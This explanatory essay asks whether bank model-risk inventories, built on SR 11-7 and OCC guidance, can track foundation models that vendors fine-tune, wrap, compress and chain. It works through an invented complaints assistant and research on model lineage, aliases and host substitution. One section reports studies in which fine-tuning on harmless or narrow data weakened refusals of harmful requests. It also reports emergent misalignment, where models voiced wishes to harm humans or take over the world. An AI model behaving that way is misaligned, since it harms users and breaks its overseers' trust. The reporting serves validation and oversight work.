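# Whether model inventories can govern foundation models that others fine-tune, prompt and chain

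## What is a model inventory, and what does it assume?

A model inventory is an organisation's record of the models it develops or uses. Each entry gives the model's purpose, owner, validation status (whether someone independent has tested it, and the result) and limits on use. US bank supervisors asked banks to keep these records, and people who write rules for AI have since borrowed the idea. In a bank, the inventory is part of model risk management, the policies for controlling harm from wrong or misused models.

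A model inventory suits a model that a bank's own staff built, or that a vendor built and sold whole. For many AI products now, one company trains a large general-purpose model, a second adapts it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth uses the product. Whether an inventory can still govern that arrangement depends on the assumptions behind it, which are easiest to see in what the supervisors originally asked for.

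### What US supervisors wanted banks to record

The central text is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 11-7. Supervisors replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

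In 2011 the supervisors defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A model has three parts, which take in data and assumptions, process them, and report the result in a form the business can use. The inputs may be judgements, but the output has to be a number, so software that writes a letter fits the definition badly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, says that some AI might count as a model and some might not, and that either way a bank should match its controls to the risk of the job the AI does.

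Model risk, in the 2011 guidance, is the potential for harm when people base decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. A model may contain errors in its theory, data or code. A sound model may also be used where it is unsuitable, because a bank applies it to a new product or because customers' behavior changes and the model is not updated. Because models can be misused, the supervisors wanted each inventory entry to record what a model is for, as well as whether it works.

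The Federal Reserve and OCC also worried about models in combination. Models use one another's outputs and share data, so one bad assumption can cause errors in several at once. Each business line could keep its own list, but the regulators wanted one named party to maintain an inventory for the whole firm, covering models in use, under development and recently retired. Internal auditors were to check that the inventory was accurate and complete.

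An entry also named people, including the model's owner, who was usually someone in the business unit that relied on the model. The owner had "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". Owners had to make sure their models went through validation and approval, report new or changed models promptly, and give validators the information they needed.

Validators test whether a model is sound for its use. The supervisors wanted them to have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Validation had three elements: studying the design and the evidence behind it, monitoring the model in operation, and comparing its outputs with what happened. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to bar the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. Banks were to review every model at least once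 a year.

These roles rested on a principle that the supervisors called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence together. A skilled analyst whom nobody has to listen to does not provide it, and neither does a senior committee that cannot follow the mathematics. The names in an inventory entry therefore matter, because an examiner can use them to identify who should have questioned the model and who had the power to stop it.

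### An entry for a credit scorecard

Credit scorecards suit this system well. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007, describes how a bank scores loan applications. The bank assigns points to facts such as length of employment, time at the current address, home ownership and income, and adds them up. It then sets a cut-off score based on how much risk it will accept. Suppose an applicant gets 45 points for six years in the same job, 60 for owning a home, 40 for nine years at the address and 65 for income. The total is 210, so the applicant passes if the cut-off is 200.

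The entry below describes an invented scorecard of this kind as of the end of 2025. Most of the entry's fields come from the list the OCC gave its examiners in 2021.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | PL-014, version 3.2 |
| Source | Built in-house |
| Owner | Head of personal lending |
| Users | Loan underwriters |
| Status | In production; approved May 2023 |
| Purpose | Rank applicants for unsecured personal loans by risk of serious arrears |
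| Restrictions on use | Loans to individuals of up to $25,000; no business loans, no mortgages |
| Inputs | Four facts from the application form |
| Other models it relies on | None |
| Output and its use | A score from 0 to 400; the bank declines applicants below 200 |
| Developer | D. Whitlock, credit analytics |
| Validator | M. Feroz, model validation |
| Last validation | March 2025: fit for purpose |
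| Next validation | March 2026 |
| Known limitations | Few applicants under 21 in the development data |
| Exceptions to policy | None |
| Expected to remain valid until | End of 2027 |

Someone inside the bank can answer every line of the inventory. The validator's job is also clear, as a worked case in the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) illustrates. In the data developers used to build a scorecard, there were 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200. The bank later finds only 30. The scorecard still ranks applicants correctly, so by that test it remains valid, but the share of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The bank can raise the cut-off, pay for a new scorecard or accept the losses. It has all the data it needs to detect such a change, although a borrower's creditworthiness normally does not show for 18 to 24 months.

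### Foundation models, fine-tuning, wrappers and chains

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. EU law regulates a similar category, "general-purpose AI models". One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with a few dozen in the invented scorecard. People could get GPT-3 to do a passable job on many tasks by describing them in ordinary language, even though its developer had not explicitly trained it for many of them.

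Most of a model's parameters are weights, which determine how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights of what are called "open-weight" models, which anyone can then download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot recall. The foundation model that a company builds on is called its base model.

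Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the inputs a company expects and the outputs it wants, so that such outputs become more likely. The company can change the model's existing weights, or freeze them and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter, that works alongside them.

A wrapper is everything that a company places around a model without changing its weights. It can include standing instructions sent with each request, documents that software looks up and adds to the request, filters that block certain answers, and tools such as a calculator or a customer database. Two products with identical weights can behave quite differently because their wrappers differ.

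In a chain, several models or tools pass results to one another. One model might sort incoming letters, another draft replies and a third check them. Banks were already combining models in a simpler way in 1997, when the OCC warned that two validated scoring models might give different overall results once used together. Its example was a lender that chose credit card customers by both their credit score and how likely they were to carry a balance. The lender would turn away some reliable people who paid in full each month and accept some weaker borrowers who did not. Performance reports on either model alone would then be misleading, so the OCC wanted the bank to monitor the two scores jointly.

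### Five assumptions

An inventory of the 2011 kind works well when five things hold. The supervisors never set them out as a list, but their instructions make most sense if all five are true:

1. A model is a distinct thing.
2. It changes only when its owner changes it.
3. One party owns it.
4. A validator can examine it.
5. Its uses are known and limited.

A model inventory assumes that models are distinct enough to count. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks that any variation of a model that warranted its own validation should have its own entry, with cross-references to the other variations. An entry could also name other models among its components. Both instructions are easy to follow for scorecards, where a new set of points makes a new version, but harder to follow if nobody can say where one model stops and a variation begins.

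A validation date is useful only if the assumption about change holds. If the bank still runs the model that its validators tested in March, the March result still counts. To support this assumption, the supervisors asked banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every alteration. Validators had to review material changes. The assumption was already harder to rely on by 2021, when the OCC suggested that validation policies might need to cover AI models whose parameters change frequently as new data arrive.

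Ownership and examination are harder to separate, because buying a model complicates both. The 2011 guidance required a bank to validate its own use of a vendor's product. The bank had to ask the vendor for test results, a clear account of the product's limitations and evidence of how it was developed. Where the vendor kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs) and on benchmarking against other models or data. It also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

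Banks had long used scores whose workings were partly secret. The FDIC noted that the details of credit bureau scores, which lenders use very widely, are mostly confidential. Banks could accept this because they could check the scores' predictions. A FICO score, the best-known kind, ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months, and a bank can compare that ranking with its own borrowers' records. A validator therefore does not always need to see inside a model. But the 2011 provisions assume that the vendor has the development evidence and could provide it. A vendor that built its product on someone else's model may not have that evidence.

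A "purpose" field is worth filling in only if a model's uses are known and limited. The OCC wanted banks to use a scoring model only for the products and loan sizes its developers had built it for. As an example of misuse, it described a bank applying a small-business model designed for loans under $250,000 to requests for $1 million. It accepted that a bank entering a new market could temporarily use an existing scorecard as a second-best option. But the bank first had to analyse whether the new customers resembled the old ones, and it had to carry out a fuller check before the launch or within about three months after it. Extending a model to a new use was therefore a decision that somebody made and somebody else could examine.

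### The complaints assistant

In an invented case, a bank buys a complaints assistant from a software vendor. The vendor downloaded an open-weight language model from a developer that has no contract with the bank, and fine-tuned it on several thousand old complaints and the replies to them. It then wrote standing instructions, such as never to promise a refund, and connected a document store that holds the bank's fee schedules and complaints policy. It also added a second model, which checks each answer before anyone at the bank sees it.

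A customer writes that the bank has charged her twice for one late payment. Software finds the relevant page of the fee schedule in the document store and sends it to the fine-tuned model with the instructions and her letter. The model drafts a reply. The checking model compares the draft with the fee schedule and either returns it for another attempt or passes it to a member of the complaints staff, who reads and sends it.

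Suppose the bank decides that this belongs in the inventory, even though it produces a letter rather than an estimate. Someone then has to fill in the fields that were easy to complete for the scorecard.

Even the identifier is hard to assign. The bank could write one entry for the whole product, or separate entries for the fine-tuned model and the checking model, perhaps with a third for the developer's base model. The version number could be the developer's or the vendor's. The bank's staff also replace the fee schedule whenever fees change, which alters what the assistant tells customers without changing the weights or instructions. It is unclear whether the entry needs a new version number each time.

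The head of complaints seems the natural owner, because that person's department uses the assistant and is responsible for its letters, but they cannot change the weights and may never have read the instructions. The vendor can change both but does not see what happens to the letters afterwards. The developer knows the most about how the base model was made but does not know that the bank uses it.

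The bank's validators can send the assistant a thousand old complaints and grade the replies. To judge the design, they would want to know what data the developer used, but the vendor may not know either. They also have to decide whether the "last validation" field should give the date of their own trial, of the vendor's tests after fine-tuning, or of the developer's tests before release.

The bank might write "drafts replies to complaints about personal accounts" under "purpose". A member of staff could still paste in a dispute over a mortgage, or a letter from a customer's lawyer, and would probably get a fluent answer. It is unclear who would write a restriction forbidding this, or who would notice a breach. The scorecard's entry ended with a date until which the bank expected the model to remain valid. For the assistant, that date depends on what the developer, the vendor and the bank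 each do next, and it is not obvious which of them could supply it.

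## When a foundation model is adapted, what counts as one model?

The complaints assistant was hard to enter in an inventory partly because it does not fit the first of the five assumptions, that a model is a distinct thing. Its files and settings are distinct enough to list, but different companies hold them and they combine in many ways, so a count that suits one purpose can mislead for another.

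### Seven ways to change the product

A developer, vendor or bank can change what the assistant writes in at least seven ways. Four alter or add to the weights, and three leave them unchanged.

| Change | What changes | Who usually holds it | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight, giving a new file as large as the old one | The company that did the training | Easily with both weight files; with difficulty from the answers |
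| Adapter | A small extra file; the base model's file stays the same | The company that trained the adapter | Yes, if the adapter is a separate file; otherwise only by comparing weights |
| Merging | A new weight file, calculated from those of two or more models | Whoever did the merging | Sometimes, by comparing the file with those of likely parents |
| Compression | The same weights, rounded so that they take up less memory | Often the company that runs the model for others | Yes from the file; from the answers, only with a statistical test |
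| Instructions | The wording of the standing instructions | The vendor, and sometimes also the developer | Only if the answers change visibly |
| Retrieval | The documents, or the rules for searching them | Often the bank | The bank would know; the vendor and developer probably would not |
| Chaining | Which models run, in what order and on what inputs | The vendor | Only from the vendor's documents or logs |

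Adapters are the clearest example of why counting models is hard. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (2021), short for "low-rank adaptation", introduced a method that trains far fewer. The developer leaves the original grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, one with 16 rows and 4,096 columns and the other with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the original grid. The 16 is the adapter's "rank", which the developer chooses. Developers often adapt only some of a model's grids, so the adapter is usually an even smaller share of the whole model.

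*BaLoRA* (2026) gives the output for an input x as Wx + BAx, where W is the frozen grid and A and B are the thin ones. The developer can keep the two parts separate while the model runs, which leaves the vendor with an untouched base model and a much smaller file. Alternatively, the developer can multiply B by A to get a full-size grid and add it permanently to W. The vendor then holds one new file, in which any of the 16.8 million numbers may differ from the base model's. An inventory that counts weight files would show a shared model with an attachment in the first case and a separate model in the second, although the assistant gives the same answers in both, apart from rounding.

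Keeping adapters separate also lets many customers share a base model. *S-LoRA* (2023) described software that serves thousands of adapters at once. Two banks using different adapters on the same vendor's machines could both correctly record the same base model.

A developer can merge several models without further training by combining their weights arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. The merged model has several parent models, each with its own history, so an inventory field for a single base model is too narrow.

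Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, and so at lower precision. The host, the company that runs a model for others, often makes this choice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven hosts and found that only Together AI published the precision at which it ran each model. Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while another host, Groq, offered the same weights at a precision it did not disclose. The name "gpt-oss-120b" in a bank's inventory would be correct for both, so it would not show which one the bank used.

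Abraham and Bucknall call changes to the wrapper, such as its instructions, documents or filters, "system-layer" changes. The term also covers routing, in which software chooses which of several models answers a request. With routing, the path through a chain can vary from one letter to the next while the product name stays the same. None of the nine AI developers in their sample disclosed in its responses which route a request had taken.

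An outsider who sees only the answers has to rely on statistics. If the advertised model's weights are public, a customer can run a copy and check whether the host's answers are ones that the copy would plausibly give. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presented such a test, which detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model more reliably than rival methods did. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warned that a dishonest host could mix genuine and substitute answers, or recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A test can also wrongly flag an honest host. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), hosts choose their own default instructions and settings for picking words, usually without documenting them, so answers can differ even when the weights match. If the weights are secret, the bank has no copy to compare, and its main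 option is to repeat its old test questions and look for changes in the answers.

### Sixty configurations, four uses

Suppose the complaints vendor keeps two versions of the base model in service and has three adapters for each version, one for current accounts, one for cards and one for loans. That gives 2 × 3 = 6 sets of weights. The bank has five sets of instructions, one for each of its brands, and two document stores, one for personal customers and one for business customers. That makes 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible configurations, which might serve only four approved uses: drafting replies, summarising complaints, sorting them by urgency and translating them.

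| What the inventory counts | Entries | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2 | Adapters, instructions and documents, and what the bank uses the models for |
| Sets of weights | 6 | Changes to instructions or documents |
| Configurations | 60 | Which differences matter, and which entries would share a fault |
| Uses | 4 | Which models serve each use, and when those models change |

The bank may never run most of the 60 configurations. If it ran them all, reviewing each one once a year, as the 2011 guidance recommended, would mean more than one review a week. A sixth set of instructions would add 12 more configurations, and a third base version would add 30. Reviewers would probably find nothing new most of the time, and would be likely to grow careless.

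Which count works best depends on what goes wrong. If the developer finds a flaw in one base version, a list of base models shows that the bank has it, but not which letters it has affected. A list of uses helps only if each entry also names its base model. If someone at the vendor deletes the line forbidding refund promises from one of the five sets of instructions, the change affects 12 configurations and possibly all four uses, but the lists of base models and of weights stay the same. Only the inventory of 60 configurations has a place to record the change, and someone would still have to tell the bank about it.

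### Fixed versions and redirected names

Whatever the bank counts as one model, it needs names that keep referring to the same thing. A fixed version, or "snapshot", refers to one set of weights for as long as the supplier offers it. An alias is a name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives "gpt-4o" as an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as a fixed version. It treats relying on the alias alone as a software defect, because the product's behaviour can then change without any change to its code.

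Abraham and Bucknall traced the alias "deepseek-chat" through the release notes of its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Starting in May 2024, DeepSeek used that name for ten successive releases over nineteen months. A bank could have kept the same name in its inventory throughout, with a validation date that applied only to the first release.

Customers can guess that a name like "chat-latest", which OpenAI's *Changelog* shows the company updating on 6 August 2026, will keep changing. Other names are less clear. Google released "gemini-3.7-flash" for general use on 13 August 2026, and the version number made the name look fixed, but eight weeks later Google withdrew the model and began sending requests for it to "gemini-3.8-flash". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version even though it has no date, while "claude-sonnet-4-5", which differs by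 one digit, is an alias for a dated version. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently referred to.

An open-weight model can also change while keeping its name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people's ratings of models change over time, excluded 23 names from its comparisons of frozen models because the model behind each name could change. Some of those names referred to Vicuna, an open-weight model that its publisher had upgraded without renaming.

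Some suppliers leave the timing of upgrades to the customer. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others, lets customers take each new default version, wait until their current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades. It gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default for OpenAI's models. A customer who refuses upgrades keeps the version it tested, but once Microsoft retires that version, requests to it return errors. So a bank can postpone the change, but eventually it has to validate a replacement or stop using the model.

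Using a fixed model version does not keep the rest of the service constant. Anthropic has committed not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it notes that its request router, safety filters and sampling software can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. The service can also differ depending on where a bank buys the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that, by default, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own service did not apply. They also found no developer that gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the developer's safety tests.

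Replicate, another of the hosts, offers better identification. It labels each deployment with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the deployment's contents and changes if they change. The complaints vendor could hash its weight file and give the bank the code, so that the bank could check that the weights it tested are the weights in use. But the bank could not tell from a hash whether a difference is trivial or serious, and the hash would not cover the instructions unless the vendor hashed those too.

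### Family trees

The open-weight model that a vendor starts from may have been adapted from another developer's model. Most of the public evidence on this comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on using models' weights to trace their descent.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the site's descriptive data on all 1.86 million models then hosted there. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep, but long lines of descent were unusual. Among fine-tuned models, they counted 191,072 parent–child pairs, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. This means that roughly one in five fine-tuned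 models had a recorded grandparent, and one in 17 a great-grandparent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models that developers had derived at least twice.

Even one round of adaptation can lose information that an inventory needs. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 cases of inheritance and found that they differed in 14.98% of them. The changes mostly loosened the terms, sometimes when the parent's licence did not allow it. A child's model card, the page describing a model's purpose and limits, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of child models had cards whose wording suggested that software had written them.

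In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) broke the losses down by type of change, using 908,449 models with a declared parent or child.

| Kind of change | Parents with no stated licence | Children with no stated licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
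| Compression | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

People who publish adapters usually omit the licence, while people who fine-tune are the most likely to replace it with a looser one. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have spent money and used private data to fine-tune a model come to think of the result as entirely their own. The researchers applied automatic rules, so their figures indicate legal risk but do not establish breaches. One merged model in their data was listed with three parents but had 19 ancestors, one of which had a licence that ruled out commercial use. A bank that checked only the model's page could easily have missed that restriction.

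The losses continue when developers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into 140,000 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a more permissive licence.

All these studies depend on what uploaders choose to declare. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that the parent field on Hugging Face is optional and nobody verifies it. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) gathered records of 2,556,240 models and could establish descent for 750,495, or about 29%. Some of the rest are originals with no parent to declare, but nobody knows how many. Training data is declared even less often. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on the site name their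 datasets in the field for them.

A validator who has the weight file can recover some of this. The method in modelDNA compares samples of weights to test whether one model descends from another, and it can estimate the proportions in which a developer merged several parents. But developers can also build on existing models without reusing their weights, by having them write or grade training data for new ones. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) searched for this wider range of dependencies in Olmo 3 Instruct, an openly documented language model, and found 409 earlier models, datasets and other components, up to eight steps back.

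A bank's vendor would probably pick a well-known base model over an obscure merge, so the rates on Hugging Face are likely higher than a careful buyer would encounter. They still matter, because the bank can learn from its vendor only what the vendor received or worked out for itself.

### Can a bank define its own unit?

In practice, a bank can decide what it means by a model and apply that definition consistently. The 2011 guidance allowed this because a variation needed its own inventory entry only if it warranted its own validation. Banks already use this discretion. Risk.net, a trade publication, asked 13 banks how they treat large language models. Its *Risk Management* page reports that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate them as models by default, while the others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decide according to the risk.

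This reply resolves much of the problem within one bank. If the bank declares the whole complaints assistant to be one model, staff know where to write the entry and validators know what to test. The number of entries no longer depends on whether the vendor keeps its adapters separate or merges them into the foundation model. The first assumption then holds by convention, which is enough to assign work and ensure that everything in the bank has an owner.

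The developer, the vendor and the bank may each use "version 2" for a different thing, so when the developer issues a warning, somebody has to work out which entries in the bank's inventory it concerns. Different ways of counting also make it harder to compare inventories between banks. Risk.net's *Model Risk* study of 44 banks found inventories as small as 25 to 74 models and one, at a very large US bank, of between 2,500 and 4,999. Much of that range must come from differences in the banks' size, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much comes from different ways of counting.

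The bank also can't tell from a definition alone when the model has changed. It could record a hash for the weights, a version number for the instructions and a date for the fee schedule, and count the assistant as a new model whenever any of them changes. It can supply the date itself, but it would have to ask the vendor for the hash and the version number.

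## Do tests of the base model still hold after someone else changes it?

Even if the vendor reports every change, the bank still has to decide which of its old test results are still valid. The developer, the vendor and any company that hosts the model can all change the complaints assistant. If only the model's owner could change it, as the inventory's second assumption holds, the bank would know when its results stopped being valid. Retesting everything after each change would be slow and expensive. Relying on the developer's tests of the base model would cost almost nothing, but it only makes sense if those tests predict how the adapted product behaves.

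Experiments suggest that some test results hold much better than others. A base model that is good at a kind of task usually stays fairly good at it after someone adapts it, but its refusals of harmful requests are much less dependable.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether these refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and tested them with 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on what OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

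| Model | Training data | Answers graded 5, before | Answers graded 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Refusals weakened unevenly across categories, with fraud among the worst affected. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers down to about 20%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. Training on a very small number of deliberately harmful examples removed most refusals. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, although EU guidance uses computing power to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

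Both models are now out of date, but researchers have found the same pattern in newer ones. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on medical exam questions only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 87.0% to 57.5%. A validator who reran only the medical questions would have missed the drop in refusals.

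Fine-tuning can reduce a larger model's safety more than a smaller one's. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. Fine-tuning can also make models safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three other families were less safe. So a validator can't estimate a fine-tuned model's safety by subtracting a standard amount from the developer's score for the base model.

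These before-and-after figures also depend on how researchers measure safety, so a different test or grader could change the conclusion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. A follow-up by the same Canadian group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automated graders judge unreliably.

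A bank that compares its own score for the assistant with the developer's published score may therefore be measuring the difference between two tests. It would do better to use the same test and grader for both the base and adapted models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also pairs each harmful training set with a matching harmless one, which separates the effect of bad data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

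### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentioned. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Some of its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. They called this "emergent misalignment". Their best-known result, that about 20% of answers were misaligned, came from eight questions they had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

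Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure-code version did significantly worse. Each model completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the open-weight models showed it in both runs of the experiment, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent cases were the largest families tested, with more than 200 billion parameters. Models that started out better aligned also tended to fall further, so a good safety score for the base model did not protect against misalignment after fine-tuning.

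For a bank, the results with financial data are more worrying. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three deliberately misaligned models on 168 questions from outside their training subjects, asking each question eight times. The model fine-tuned on finance gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the medical model and 27.3% for the sports model. Size therefore seems to offer less protection when a model is fine-tuned on bad advice than when it is fine-tuned on bad code.

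*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect to be brittle and highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. For example, differences in answer length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Under hostile prompts, though, one large model whose training had been stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

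Some of the several thousand old replies that the complaints vendor is training on probably misled customers or wrongly rejected their claims, although the vendor did not choose them for that reason. These experiments do not show how many such replies would be too many. A validator can address this with fairly little effort by reading a sample of the training data, if the vendor allows it, and by asking the finished assistant some questions unrelated to complaints.

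### When tests of the base model do predict

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, provide the strongest evidence that upstream tests are useful. They wanted to predict which base models would do well after further training. Because a base model is bad at following instructions before that training, they gave it pairs of answers instead of asking it to write its own, and checked which answer it rated as more likely. In each pair, one answer met every criterion for a good reply and the other broke some of them. They built 28,683 such tests in four fields, one of which was law and finance.

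Across 16 base models, scores on these tests had a correlation above 0.90 with how well the models' instruction-tuned versions performed in the same fields. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rose exactly in step, and 0 that they were unrelated. When the researchers trained three of the models themselves, a smaller model that had scored higher did overtake a larger one. General knowledge tests, which developers often publish, only weakly predicted performance on open-ended health questions.

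Smaller experiments suggest that some abilities carry over better than others. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of data, then fine-tuned them. Across 20 tests, the average correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. Scores on science and common-sense questions carried over well, but scores on tests of fine distinctions in meaning, such as whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, carried over badly. These models are tiny by current standards, but the finding matters for a product that has to distinguish complaints about a fee from complaints about how staff explained it.

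A validator with access to the weights may predict some of the damage from fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded internal activity while the models processed test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards.

So the complaints vendor has good reason to test base models on tasks like answering complaints before choosing one, and the bank can reasonably ask to see the results. But a high correlation only means that better base models tend to become better products, so a particular product may still not be good enough. Li and colleagues also mostly compared base models with general-purpose versions of them, whereas the vendor has fine-tuned its model on one narrow kind of letter.

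### Changes by the supplier

The assistant's behavior might change even if neither the vendor nor the bank changes it, because a host has changed how it runs the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked for such differences by running the published weights themselves and comparing the answers with those from hosts. They tested 31 endpoints (addresses where customers send requests to a particular model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

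A mismatch does not necessarily mean a worse model. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far two endpoints' answers diverged and how far apart they scored on a coding test. Still, the differences can be big enough to matter. According to *Token Arena* (2026), 19 endpoints offering gpt-oss-120b scored between 80.5% and 86.2% on another coding test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model limit text to different lengths, so a long complaint with attachments might fit at one host but not another.

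The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 failed a check of which model was answering. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 28 endpoints on six platforms by asking obscure questions that the genuine model always answers in the same way, even if wrongly. Seven endpoints did not match the genuine model. A bank is unlikely to buy from such a reseller directly, but it may not know whether its vendor does.

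With established hosts, the more likely problem is an unannounced update. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints for over four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. None occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Asked about suspected changes, two hosts said they could not share details, and one added that it made changes regularly.

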